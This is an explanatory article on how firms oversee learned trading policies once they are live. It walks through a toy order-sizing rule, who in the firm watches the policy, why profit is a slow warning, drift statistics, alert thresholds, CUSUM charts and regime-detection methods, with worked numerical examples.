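# Monitoring learned trading policies in production: drift, readable rules and compliance

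## What is a learned trading policy, and who watches it once it is live?

A learned trading policy is a trained model that takes market conditions and a firm's current position as input and outputs whether to buy, sell or wait, how much to trade, and sometimes at what price. Banks, brokers and funds have automated their trading for decades, mostly with rules written by people. A learned policy instead gets its rule from training, either on past data or by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A reviewer can learn little from the code about what the policy will do with a given order, so the firm has to monitor the policy's behaviour on real orders.

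Much of the work on learned trading policies concerns execution, which means buying or selling a set quantity without moving the price against the trader. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) estimates that this problem affects about a trillion dollars of daily turnover across global equities and futures. A client or portfolio manager fixes the total order, and the execution policy sets the size of each piece. A bad execution policy trades too fast, too slowly or at too high a cost. A policy can also set the position itself, before that step, and a mistake then leaves the firm holding the wrong amount.

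### State, action, reward and policy

Four terms from RL describe any such system, and *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) defines them for finance. The state is the information available at the moment of decision: prices, volumes, the current holding and perhaps company or economic data. The action is the trading decision, chosen either from a short list (buy, sell, hold) or, as with order size, from a continuous range. The reward is a number that scores each action, and the policy is the mapping from states to actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

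Hoque and colleagues write a typical reward as a weighted sum:

reward = α × return − β × risk − κ × cost + δ × compliance

People choose the weights in the reward function. Compliance is only one term in the sum, so if δ is small, a large enough return outweighs the penalty for breaking a rule. Training will then favour policies that break the rule whenever doing so increases the total reward. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, therefore want firms to review the reward function before deployment as strictly as any other risk policy.

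JPMorgan's early execution system, LOXM, had all these parts. Vaslav Glukhov, then the bank's head of e-trading research for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described it at a conference covered in Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018). The action was "how much to place, what price, and for how long". Glukhov's team simulated the orders, their fills and their market impact (the price movement that an order itself causes), then fed the reward back to the model. Simulation avoids losing real money on exploratory orders, but the policy then learns from assumptions about how other traders would have reacted.

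### A sizing rule small enough to work by hand

Aldridge and Krawciw use a toy policy that fits on one line:

desired size = η − θc, cut off at −L and L

Here η is the signal, the size the desk would trade if cost played no part. The trading cost is c, the policy's sensitivity to that cost is θ, and L is the position limit. Positive sizes are purchases and negative sizes are sales. With their values of θ = 0.2 and L = 1.5, the rule gives sizes like these:

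| Signal η | Cost c | η − 0.2c | Size after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | buy 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | buy 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | buy 1.5 |

A higher cost reduces a buy order, and the limit binds only when the signal is strong. The cost c varies around zero, and a positive c makes buying more expensive and selling more rewarding. A signal of −1.0 with a cost of 2.0 therefore gives a sale of 1.4, not 0.6.

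The formula is the solution to a small optimisation problem. For each order the policy picks the size z, within the limit, that minimises

cz + (z − η)² / 2θ

The first term is the cost of trading. The second is a penalty for departing from the size in the signal, which weakens as θ grows. In the second row of the table, trading the full 1.0 scores 2.0, while trading 0.6 scores 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, and no other size scores lower. With its sign reversed, the sum of the two terms is a reward function, so θ shows how the reward weighs cost against signal.

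The example uses synthetic data, and a real policy would spread its sensitivity to cost over thousands of weights instead of one readable number. The toy example is useful because every change in it has a known cause.

### One order, from signal to record

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private-sector body that develops standards for wholesale markets. Its February 2026 review, *AI in Trading*, describes a currency dealer's system in layers. Models turn market data, positions and news into signals. Other models predict prices, measure risk and estimate market impact. Pricing and execution algorithms then decide how, where and when to trade, and automated controls check position, size and price limits before each trade.

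If the toy rule runs in a path of that kind and one unit stands for 10,000 shares, a signal of 1.0 and a cost of 2.0 produce an output of 0.6, or 6,000 shares. An execution algorithm splits this parent order into smaller child orders. Automatic checks, called pre-trade controls, can block each child order before it reaches a trading venue. FMSB places these checks outside the AI layer so that a fault that turns 6,000 shares into 60,000 does not also disable them.

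Suppose the share price is $50.00 when the policy sets the size, and 5,500 shares fill at an average of $50.03. The gap of three cents a share, or $165 in total, is the implementation shortfall on the filled part. The other 500 shares may cost more later or never trade. A useful record holds the inputs exactly as the policy received them, the version of the policy, the size it chose, any order that a control blocked, and the fills with their times. Without the inputs and the version, nobody can rerun the policy on the same situation.

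The unfilled part matters as much as the three cents. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that a policy may improve average shortfall and still be unacceptable because it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk.

### A forecast inside fixed rules, or a policy that sets the size

Many trading systems use machine learning but have no learned policy. FMSB gives the example of an algorithm that targets the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of all trades over a period, weighted by trade size. Learned models forecast price and volume, and ordinary code splits, schedules and executes the order. If the volume forecast is wrong, the algorithm trades at the wrong pace, but a person can read the rule that turned the forecast into a size.

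The toy formula can describe either arrangement. If a model forecasts η and a person wrote the rest, including θ = 0.2, the system is a forecast inside a fixed rule, and changing its sensitivity to cost requires an edit that somebody can see and approve. If training also sets θ, the system is a policy that chooses size, and its sensitivity to cost can change without anyone editing the formula.

The firm can score a volume forecast against the volume that traded, but it can't check an order size the same way, because the market shows what happened after an order of 6,000 shares and not what would have happened after 4,000. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* therefore recommends judging the policy against an execution schedule that had the same parent order and the same information, rather than against the profit of the portfolio that generated the order.

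### Frozen, retrained on a schedule, or learning live

A frozen policy keeps the parameters it had at release. Its orders still vary from minute to minute because the state varies. A vendor may call this "adaptive", although the policy is not learning. In the toy rule, θ stays at 0.2 while the size changes with η and c. A frozen policy can become outdated when the market changes, but the firm always knows which policy it is running.

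Scheduled retraining replaces the policy's parameters at intervals. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund that retrains its model every month on all the data so far. JPMorgan does something similar with Adaptive 3.0, a currency algorithm that adjusts how fast it executes. Reza Gholizadeh of JPMorgan says in an early 2026 interview with The TRADE, *JP Morgan on FX algos, Adaptive 3.0, and the next phase*, that the team replays client orders at different levels of urgency, typically over the latest six months of market history. A six-month window keeps the tuning more current than a growing one, but it drops last year's crisis from the sample. With either window, the firm can compare the old and new versions before switching.

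A policy that updates while it trades has no such pause. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two dealers use RL agents to make markets in corporate bonds. The agents learn continuously from their own executions and adjust spreads, quotes and order sizes with little human input. In such a policy, θ might be 0.20 at the open and 0.26 by noon, so unless the firm saves copies along the way, it will have no copy of the version that sent a disputed order.

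Public descriptions often leave it unclear which arrangement a firm uses. One example is Aiden, the RL execution platform of Royal Bank of Canada (RBC). In *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, Hilton, writing as a senior RBC executive, says that the algorithm learns from its performance both during and after the trade. This could mean that its weights change while an order is in progress, or that the policy responds to the fills so far and engineers retrain it afterwards.

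The difference matters for oversight because the usual approach to model risk relies on validation before release and periodic review. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that this approach assumes a model behaves stably between reviews, which a continuously retrained system does not. But FMSB holds that existing principles still work for models that update on live data, provided that the firm tests the update process and adds real-time checks in proportion to the risk.

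### Where firms use such models

FMSB sorts current uses into support tools, input modules and system logic. Support tools, such as software that turns a chat message into a trade ticket, mostly do not interact with the market directly. Input modules supply forecasts or liquidity measures to a larger system, and practitioners cite them most often. System logic covers components that make decisions, such as an order router that picks venues or splits a parent order. A learned policy that sets order size belongs in this group.

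FMSB reports that AI in trading sits inside larger systems under human supervision, with independent controls that do not themselves rely on AI. It found no fully autonomous trading in wholesale markets and understands that firms do not use generative AI to trade directly. The review draws on conversations with practitioners from FMSB's own membership and does not count firms or models, so it is a better guide to how large dealers describe their systems than to how common each use is. More detailed advice may follow. Lambert (2026), in *AI in Markets*, quotes the working group's chair, David Shelton of Bank of America, on plans for good-practice guidance covering model risk and trading controls.

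LOXM was one of the earliest named systems. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017) reported a successful European test and plans for a worldwide rollout. Glukhov's talk followed in 2018. It is unclear whether LOXM still handles orders.

JPMorgan next launched Deep Neural Network for Algo Execution (DNA) in April 2019 to choose order placement and execution style in currency trading, according to The TRADE's *JP Morgan doubles down on machine learning for FX algorithms*. FX Markets' *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later withdrew the model because of complexity and trouble interpreting the data, and turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients. The news was public by 13 November 2023, when *ML in finance needs explainability or will fail* (mrzepczynski, 2023) quoted it. Glukhov had warned the conference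 in 2018 that the bank could not answer clients and regulators by pointing at what the machine had learned.

Aiden, which RBC launched in October 2020, has lasted longer (Markets Media, *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform*, 2020). RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes its task as a series of decisions about how many shares to buy at each step, which is order sizing in the plain sense. A second algorithm, which aims at the price prevailing when the order arrives, followed in 2022, and the VWAP version later went live in the UK and Europe. RBC still listed Aiden as an RL trading platform on its website in January 2026. The bank now uses the name more widely, so later mentions may not refer to the trading system. In an October 2026 RBC release, "Aiden" is a platform for all 8,000 capital-markets staff, with tools for drafting research and pitchbooks.

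These accounts establish that RL has reached live execution, but they give much less evidence of how well it works. Hilton reports more than 200 inputs but no slippage figures, and Informa Connect calls LOXM very successful without giving a number. Nasdaq gives figures for Dynamic M-ELO, an order type that uses AI to set how long an order must wait before it can trade. Basar (2024), in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*, quotes the chief executive as saying that volumes and fill rates both rose 20%. These are the company's own figures, volume can rise for many reasons, and the model sets a waiting time rather than an order size.

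Academic studies publish measurements but seldom involve live trading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a well-known 2006 study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues, who trained and tested execution policies on a year and a half of millisecond order-book data from Nasdaq. Each policy had a few minutes to sell a block of shares, then sold any remainder at whatever price was available. The survey does not count the study as a confirmed field deployment because the policies were tested on historical data.

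### Who watches

FMSB wants a market-facing AI strategy to have two identifiable owners, one for the code and a business owner who oversees the strategy's use and risk. The business owner will normally sit on or near the trading desk. Traders see orders and fills as they happen, and FMSB leaves the final power to intervene with them. They need alerts, a way to intervene, and an understanding of how the policy normally behaves. Because the desk also makes money from the policy, other teams have good reason to assess it independently.

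Large firms commonly divide the work as shown below, though titles vary and a small fund may give several of these jobs to one person.

- **Risk** sets limits such as L and watches total exposure across desks. If the toy policy puts out 1.5 day after day, the limit is deciding the size and the policy is not, and risk staff should ask why.
- **Model validation** tests the policy before release and at intervals afterwards, independently of the people who built it. SR 11-7, the guidance that US banking supervisors issued in 2011, called for this independence, along with ongoing monitoring and analysis of outcomes. FMSB's minimum is that the same inputs reproduce the same output.
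- **Compliance** looks at conduct: market-abuse law, duties to clients, the rules of each venue. An order can be well inside L and still belong to a pattern that the law forbids.
- **Internal audit** runs none of these controls. Its staff come back months later, pull a sample of alarms and releases, and check whether somebody answered the alarm and approved the version. They report to the board or its audit committee, not to the desk.

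It is hard to tell how many firms have this working for learned policies. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they polled had no operational governance framework for agentic AI, meaning software that acts with some independence. The poll ran on LinkedIn with self-selected respondents, and it covered more than trading. Their count of regulatory filings is firmer. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

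## What should a firm measure, and why is profit a slow warning?

A firm can measure a learned trading policy's input data, its orders, the prices at which those orders fill, and the money it makes or loses. Profit matters most, but it is so noisy that a policy can stop working more than a year before the profit record gives good evidence of it. The other measurements give earlier evidence, but of fewer kinds of fault.

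| Group | What to measure | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing or late values, and the distribution of each input | A price feed freezes, or volatility leaves the range in the training data |
| Actions | Order size, turnover, share of market volume, how often a limit binds | The policy trades at its maximum size most of the time |
| Execution | Fill rate, slippage, implementation shortfall | Orders fill late, partly or at worse prices |
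| Profit | Return after costs, and how much it varies | The forecast behind the trades no longer works |

Few published tests of these measures involve a learned policy trading real money. Most of the evidence comes from statistical theory, credit-scoring data and simulations, and a little comes from real orders.

### Inputs, orders and fills

Input checks start with whether the data arrived on time and in the right units. Osterrieder (2025), in *MLOps and Production ML in Finance*, teaches that most apparent drops in a model's performance come from data bugs, such as missing fields, rather than drift. The lecture gives no figures, but the checks take little effort and a firm should run them before any statistical test.

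Turnover is the amount of trading relative to the size of the portfolio. *FR-LUX* (Zhang, 2025), a simulation study of an RL portfolio policy, calculates it by adding up the absolute changes in portfolio weights, so moving from 60% shares and 40% bonds to an even split is a turnover of 20%. Some firms halve the sum, so two desks need to check that they use the same formula before comparing figures. The policy's participation rate is its share of market volume, so trading 5,500 of the 55,000 shares traded is a rate of 10%. A policy that keeps its order size constant can still come to account for a large share of trading if market volume falls.

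A limit can keep a fault from showing in the order sizes, so the firm should track how often the limit binds. Under the earlier toy rule, size = η − 0.2c with a limit of 1.5, the limit binds on 13% of decisions if the cost c is zero and the signal η has a standard normal distribution. If a change at the data vendor doubles every signal, the limit binds on 45% of decisions, but the largest order is still 1.5.

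Two input changes can also cancel out, leaving the average order unchanged. In the toy rule, a rise of 0.1 in the average signal offsets a rise of 0.5 in the average cost. The firm therefore needs to watch inputs and actions separately. It can also track how order size moves with cost (the cost–decision covariance) for evidence of whether the policy itself has changed.

Slippage is the gap between a trade's price and a reference price, often the midpoint between the best bid and offer when the policy decided to trade. The full form of implementation shortfall also counts the part of the order that never traded. In the earlier 6,000-share order, slippage on the filled part was $165, or 6 basis points (hundredths of a percent). If the price has risen by 20 cents when the order expires, the 500 unfilled shares add $100. The full shortfall is then $265 before fees, or about 9 basis points of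 the intended $300,000.

Execution figures can also explain a change in profit. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that adding execution delays in TradeArena, a simulated benchmark, cut the average return from 0.423 to 0.330. The fill rate fell from 88% to 72%, and slippage costs rose by about half. Anyone looking only at returns would have seen the drop but not its cause. The averages cover three random seeds, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

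### Eighteen months to notice that the profit has gone

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Suppose a policy makes $20 million in an average year after financing costs, with a standard deviation of $10 million. Its annual Sharpe ratio is 2, which is very good. If the policy then loses its edge and expected profit falls to zero, the firm needs enough data to tell whether poor results come from the lost edge or from bad luck.

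Suppose the firm accepts a 5% chance of condemning a policy that still works and wants an 80% chance of catching one that doesn't. Under a normal distribution, those requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, or 2.49 together. Over T years, expected profit grows in proportion to T, but its standard deviation grows only with √T. The gap between a working policy and a dead one is therefore 2√T standard errors. Setting that equal to 2.49 gives

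T = (2.49 / 2)² ≈ 1.5 years

A working policy should make about $31 million over those 18 months or so, with a standard deviation of $12.4 million. The firm raises the alarm if profit is below $10.5 million. One in five policies that have stopped working will make more than that by luck and won't trigger the alarm.

The wait grows quickly for weaker policies. A fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0 takes (2.49 / 1)² ≈ 6 years to notice. A fall from 2 to 1 takes equally long, and by then the policy has lost half its edge but still makes money. A fall from 0.5 to 0 takes about 25 years.

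This arithmetic assumes that returns are independent, roughly normal and equally volatile throughout. It also assumes that the firm knows the original Sharpe ratio, that the edge vanished at the start of the test period, and that the firm tests once, on a date chosen in advance. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five recurring errors, including wrongly assuming independent, normal returns and ignoring how much data a test needs. If good and bad periods tend to persist, each extra day adds less information, so the firm has to wait longer.

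The starting ratio is often too high as well. Harvey (2013) describes a common practice of halving the Sharpe ratio from a backtest, a test on past data. If a backtested ratio of 2 is really 1, the firm needs six years instead of 18 months.

Checking profit every day doesn't shorten the wait. An annual Sharpe ratio of 2 is 0.126 a day, so the wait is (2.49 / 0.126)², or about 390 trading days, which is the same year and a half. Daily data improve the estimate of volatility much more than the estimate of average profit.

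A sudden disaster is easier to spot than a gradual loss of edge. If this policy loses $30 million in a morning, it has lost three annual standard deviations, and the firm doesn't need a statistical test to see the problem. Volatility, like profit, can fail to reveal a gradual loss, as Sanderink (2026) found in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*.

### Fills arrive faster than years of profit

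A busy execution policy produces hundreds of fills a day, while a portfolio produces one daily return. Zovko, at Barclays, calculated in *Navigating dark liquidity* (2017) how many fills a trader needs to measure trading costs in dark pools, venues that don't display orders. The typical cost was about 0.5 basis points per fill, against random price movement of about 12 basis points between fills. Zovko squares the ratio of price movement to cost and gets about 570 fills.

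At that figure, the effect is only as large as one standard error. Detecting it with the 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power used above for profit would take about 3,500 fills. A busy desk may collect that many in days, but a small one may need months.

Fills from the same order are not independent, because one price trend affects them all, so it is safer to count parent orders. Suppose shortfall has a standard deviation of 30 basis points from order to order, and the average worsens by 3 basis points. The firm needs about 620 orders to detect the change, which takes about three weeks for a desk that handles 40 a day. *RL-Exec* (2025) uses a stricter count. It tests a learned policy for selling bitcoin in ten time windows a day, but averages each day's results into a single observation.

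Rosenthal's *Performance Metrics for Algorithmic Traders* (2009) uses the small orders within a large one to separate skill in execution, market timing and scheduling from luck. Zovko saves time another way, by measuring the suspected cause instead of the price. If a public trade follows a dark fill within milliseconds, somebody may have reacted to that fill. Each fill gets a p-value, the probability of a gap that short if trading were normal, and Fisher's method combines these p-values. Five fills with p-values of 0.10 are each unremarkable, but their combined p-value is about 0.01. In Barclays' London data from 2016, fills with the most suspicious timing had about three times the slippage of fills with no sign of a leak.

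Execution data can't replace profit as a measure when the policy also chooses the position. If a buy signal is good, the price tends to rise while the order is still filling, which raises the shortfall. When the signal stops working, that cost disappears and execution can look better. Slippage can also come from a competing buyer, as Zovko warns. A trader who slows down in response may end up paying more.

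### Has the distribution changed?

Inputs and order sizes are available before any fill. The firm can compare their recent distribution with a baseline, such as the training data or the month before approval. The population stability index (PSI) does this by sorting values into bins:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

Here q is the baseline share of values in a bin, p is the live share, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose the bins divide baseline volatility into quarters:

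| Volatility | Baseline q | Live p | (p − q) ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |

The total is about 0.13. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The lowest bin holds 40% of live values against 25% at baseline, and the lowest two together hold 65% against 50%. Both gaps are 15 percentage points and no other gap is larger, so KS is 0.15.

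Unlike PSI, KS depends on the order of the bins. If the live shares were 20, 40, 15 and 25%, PSI would still be 0.13 but KS would fall to 0.10. PSI therefore suits categories with no natural order, such as trading venues. KS can use the raw values of a continuous input, so the firm doesn't have to choose bin edges.

PSI becomes infinite if only one of the two samples has values in a bin, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). The formula that Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) use in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* leaves out any bin with no live values. With live shares of 50, 25, 25 and 0%, PSI is infinite under the first convention and 0.17 under the second. A firm should find out which convention its software uses.

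### Where the alert thresholds come from

Many firms do nothing when PSI is below 0.10, investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model when it is above 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues trace these thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E.M. Lewis and call them arbitrary. Osterrieder puts the upper threshold at 0.20. Neither set of thresholds is based on an estimate of how much drift a trading policy can tolerate.

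The thresholds also ignore sample size. If nothing has changed, the number of observations times PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. With four bins, the product exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time. The traffic light is amber for the example above whether there are 50 independent observations or 10,000. With 50, the product is 6.6, which chance could plausibly explain. With 10,000, it is about 1,330, which is far too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

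Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 observations in ten bins with no underlying change, and PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of them. With 500 observations and a true shift of 0.1, PSI almost never reached 0.25. This is weaker evidence of missed changes than it seems, because a large sample should give a reading near 0.1. Their credit data from a South African financial firm are better evidence. One sample of 10,000 had a PSI of 0.015, well within the green range, although the change was far too large to be due to chance.

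KS has the opposite problem when a firm uses it as a significance test. Du Pisanie and colleagues take 100,000 customers and raise the share of men from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects stability over a change few lenders would care about. A trading system can collect a sample that large in a day.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a test that allows for a tolerable shift, but their recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 observations in 20 equal bins, it is only 0.15 percentage points per bin. A trading desk would do better to set the tolerance by how much a shift changes its orders. In the toy rule, a rise of 0.5 in average cost cuts the average buy order by 0.1 units, or 1,000 shares. The desk can tolerate that drift if a difference of 1,000 shares doesn't matter to it.

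All these tests assume independent observations, which market data rarely are. Volatility barely changes from one minute to the next, so the 390 minutes of a US trading day may carry only as much information as a few independent readings. A test that treats all 390 as independent will raise alarms on ordinary days. Du Pisanie and colleagues set cut-offs by drawing simulated samples from the baseline and measuring how much the statistic varies by chance. For trading inputs, the firm should draw whole days at a time, so that minutes in the simulated samples are as closely related as they are in real data.

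### Ten false alarms a day

RBC's Aiden has more than 200 inputs. A firm that tests 200 inputs every day at the 5% level should expect ten false alarms a day, or about 2,500 a year, when nothing is wrong. At the 1% level, it should still expect two a day. Researchers have the same problem when they search for trading signals. *Backtesting* gives the example of 100 candidate variables, some of which will look significant by luck.

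The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. For 200 inputs, the cut-off becomes 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to about 5%. The firm would still have false alarms on about a dozen days a year, and it would take longer to detect real faults. In the simple test behind the Sharpe calculation, the stricter cut-off would triple the data needed.

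The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the next with 2 × 0.05/200, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that falls below its own cut-off, and flags that input and every input ranked before it. This suits a team that can investigate several alerts and accept that a few will be false.

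Correcting for multiple tests matters for execution results too. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) compares two execution methods in trading experiments across several markets. Among the first seven markets, one had average slippage of −1.48 for method A and 3.72 for method B, with a p-value of 0.008. The other six had p-values above 0.3. A Bonferroni correction for seven tests lowers the 5% cut-off to 0.0071, which the 0.008 result narrowly misses.

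These methods do not correct for the overlap between one day's test and the next. If each test uses the last 20 days, today's sample shares 19 days with yesterday's, and one odd day can keep an alarm on for a month. Osterrieder calls alert fatigue the main reason that monitoring fails, and recommends paging someone only for critical alerts. For a trading policy, the firm could put input alarms in a daily list and page someone only if order size or slippage also moves.

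### Control charts

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart accumulates evidence from one day to the next. It subtracts the normal level and a small allowance from each reading, adds the result to a running sum, and resets the sum to zero if it turns negative. Suppose daily slippage normally averages 2.0 basis points, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the allowance is 0.5. Readings of 2.9, 3.4, 2.2 and 4.0 take the sum to 0.4, 1.3, 1.0 and 2.5. A common alarm threshold is five standard deviations, which is 5.0 here.

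With those settings, and if readings are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once every 930 days. A lasting rise of one standard deviation triggers the alarm in about ten days. A firm that runs many charts also needs to correct for their number, because 200 charts would produce about one false alarm a week.

CUSUM can also make profit a faster warning. It is often said to take 40 years to determine whether an investment manager's portfolio beats its benchmark. Yashchin and co-authors applied CUSUM to this problem, and their chart could detect performance no better than the benchmark in 40 months, and underperformance sooner. Forty months is still a long time for a trading desk. A lower alarm level would speed up detection further, but it would also flag more managers who are still good.

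### A simpler policy run in parallel

When slippage rises, the policy may be performing worse, or trading may have become more expensive for everyone. A firm can distinguish between these explanations by running a simpler policy alongside the live one in shadow mode. The simpler policy receives the same orders and data at the same moments, but its own orders never reach the market. For execution, it might split each order evenly over time.

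Both policies face the same price movements, so subtracting one shortfall from the other cancels much of the noise. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 30 basis points and the correlation between them is 0.95. The difference then has a standard deviation of 9.5 basis points, and the firm can detect a 3-basis-point deterioration relative to the simple policy in about 62 orders instead of 620. If the correlation is below 0.5, the subtraction adds noise.

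*RL-Exec* uses this design on recorded bitcoin data. The learned policy and its simple baselines trade at the same times, under the same fees and assumptions about market impact, and the statistical tests use the daily differences between them. The paper applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction when it compares the policy with several baselines.

The simple policy's fills are only estimates, which matters most when judging the effect of order size. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests an execution algorithm on a year of S&P 500 futures data in a simulator with no market impact, so, as the paper acknowledges, the measured cost has no component that grows with order size. Buying 60,000 shares can then look as cheap per share as buying 6,000. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* likewise treats a shadow portfolio as protection against hindsight,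 but not as evidence about real fills or operational losses.

A change in the gap between the two policies is more reliable than the gap itself, as long as the errors in the estimated fills stay about the same. Those errors are most likely to change when liquidity dries up, which is when the firm most needs the comparison.

A firm can avoid estimating the simple policy's fills by sending it some real orders. Osterrieder, using credit scoring as the example, suggests giving a rival model 20% of the traffic for two to four weeks. That is too short for the trading desk above. Because each order goes to only one policy, the noise no longer cancels, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,900 orders, or more than four months at 40 orders a day. A smaller trial could still be useful, because the firm can use the trial's real fills to correct its estimates for the parallel policy.

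## Can a firm detect a regime shift before losses reveal it?

A firm can often detect a regime shift early if the shift changes the data that the policy receives, such as volatility or the balance between buying and selling. If only the relation between these inputs and future prices has changed, checking the inputs cannot reveal the shift, and the firm has to wait for outcomes. Some outcomes arrive long before the firm has a convincing profit record, but acting on them has drawbacks. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations and historical data.

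### Three kinds of drift

Input drift is a change in the distribution of a model's input data. For example, wider spreads after a bank failure might raise the average cost c in the earlier toy rule, size = η − 0.2c, by 0.5. The rule would then send smaller buy orders, as its designers intended, but it may be working with costs that never occurred in training.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose a signal η of 1.0 used to precede a price rise of 10 basis points the next day and now precedes no rise. Signals of every size arrive as often as before, so the policy sends the same orders, and the desk pays trading costs with no expected gain.

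Policy drift is a change in what the policy does in the same situation. If a monthly retraining raises the policy's sensitivity to cost from 0.20 to 0.26, a signal of 1.0 with a cost of 2.0 produces an order of 0.48 instead of 0.6, even if the market has not changed. The firm can check for policy drift at any time by running the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs.

How early a firm can detect a regime shift depends on whether the shift causes input drift, concept drift or both. The population stability index compares one period with another. The next three methods instead update with every new observation, so they suit a firm that wants to know today whether something changed this week.

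### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats the market as always being in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. *Conformal bandits* (2025) describes a model with bull, neutral and bear states. It specifies the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the distribution of returns within each state. Software estimates all three from past data.

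Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% in a calm market and 3% in a crisis, and average zero in both. The chance of moving from calm to crisis overnight is 2%, and the chance of a crisis continuing is 95%. Yesterday's probability of a crisis was 5%.

The first step carries that probability forward, before today's return arrives:

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.65%

The second step uses the return to update the probability of each state. The market falls 3%, and a return of that size is about 18 times as likely in a crisis (density 0.0807) as in a calm market (0.0044). Weighting each density by its state's probability gives 0.0054 for crisis and 0.0041 for calm, so the probability of a crisis rises to 56%. A second 3% fall would raise it to 96%, while a move of only 0.5% would instead lower it to 31%.

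The arithmetic also shows why regime detectors are hard to tune. With a 50% threshold, a desk would cut its orders after one bad day and restore them the next, but with a 90% threshold it would trade through the second fall at full size.

Estimating an HMM does not name its states. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026), which builds an HMM into an RL portfolio policy, fits three states to eight measures of market stress. It labels the state with the highest average VIX, an index of the volatility implied by US share options, as "crisis". Of the other two, it labels the one with the higher average share return as "bull". The three states were clearly separated in the training data, with annual share volatility of 9.4%, 18.1% and 44.4%. Each date's label uses only data up to that date. Charts of past regimes often use later data too, which makes the start of a crisis look much easier to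 spot than it was.

Hidden Markov models usually assume that returns within each state follow a normal distribution, which causes false alarms. Under that assumption, a calm market moves 3% or more about once in 370 days, but real markets do so more often. *Regime-Based Portfolio Allocation Using Hidden Markov Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests heavier-tailed distributions to improve its own model. Changing the distribution won't help with a new kind of crisis, though, because the model can only assign the crisis to one of its existing states.

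### Bayesian online change-point detection

Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, needs no list of states. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change. For each new observation, the method:

1. calculates how likely the observation is under each run length, using only the data in that run;
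2. multiplies by the chance that the run continued, or, for a run that starts now, by the chance of a change;
3. rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose eight of the last ten incoming market orders were buys and, for simplicity, that all ten certainly belong to one regime. If we began with no opinion about the share of buys, there is now a 25% chance that the next order is a sell. In a new regime with no record, the chance is 50%. If regimes last 60 orders on average, the chance of a change before any given order is 1 in 60. One sell then raises the probability of a recent change to only 3%, while three in a row raise it to 19% and six to 62%.

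The probability depends heavily on the assumed length of a regime. If the firm had assumed 600 orders instead of 60, the probability after six sells would be only 14%.

Tsaknaki, Lillo and Mazzarisi (2023) applied the method to market data in *Online Learning of Order Flow and Market Impact with Bayesian Change-Point Detection*. Large investors split their orders, so buys tend to follow buys for long periods. The paper extends the method to allow for this correlation within a regime. The extended version predicted order flow and market impact more accurately in real time than models without regimes. This is useful evidence for an execution desk, although better predictions of order flow may not improve trading results.

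### CUSUM, worked to an alarm

The CUSUM chart, which earlier accumulated rises in slippage, also works for a reading that ought to stay high. For a downward change the recursion is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − xₜ) − κ)

xₜ is the latest reading, μ₀ is its normal average, and κ is the allowance. The sum C now grows when readings are more than κ below μ₀.

Suppose a model ranks shares each day, and x is the rank correlation between its ranking and the returns that followed. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. x normally averages 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The allowance is half a standard deviation, or 0.05, and the alarm threshold is 0.40.

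| Day | Reading x | 0.08 − x − 0.05 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| 5 | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 6 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.49 (alarm) |

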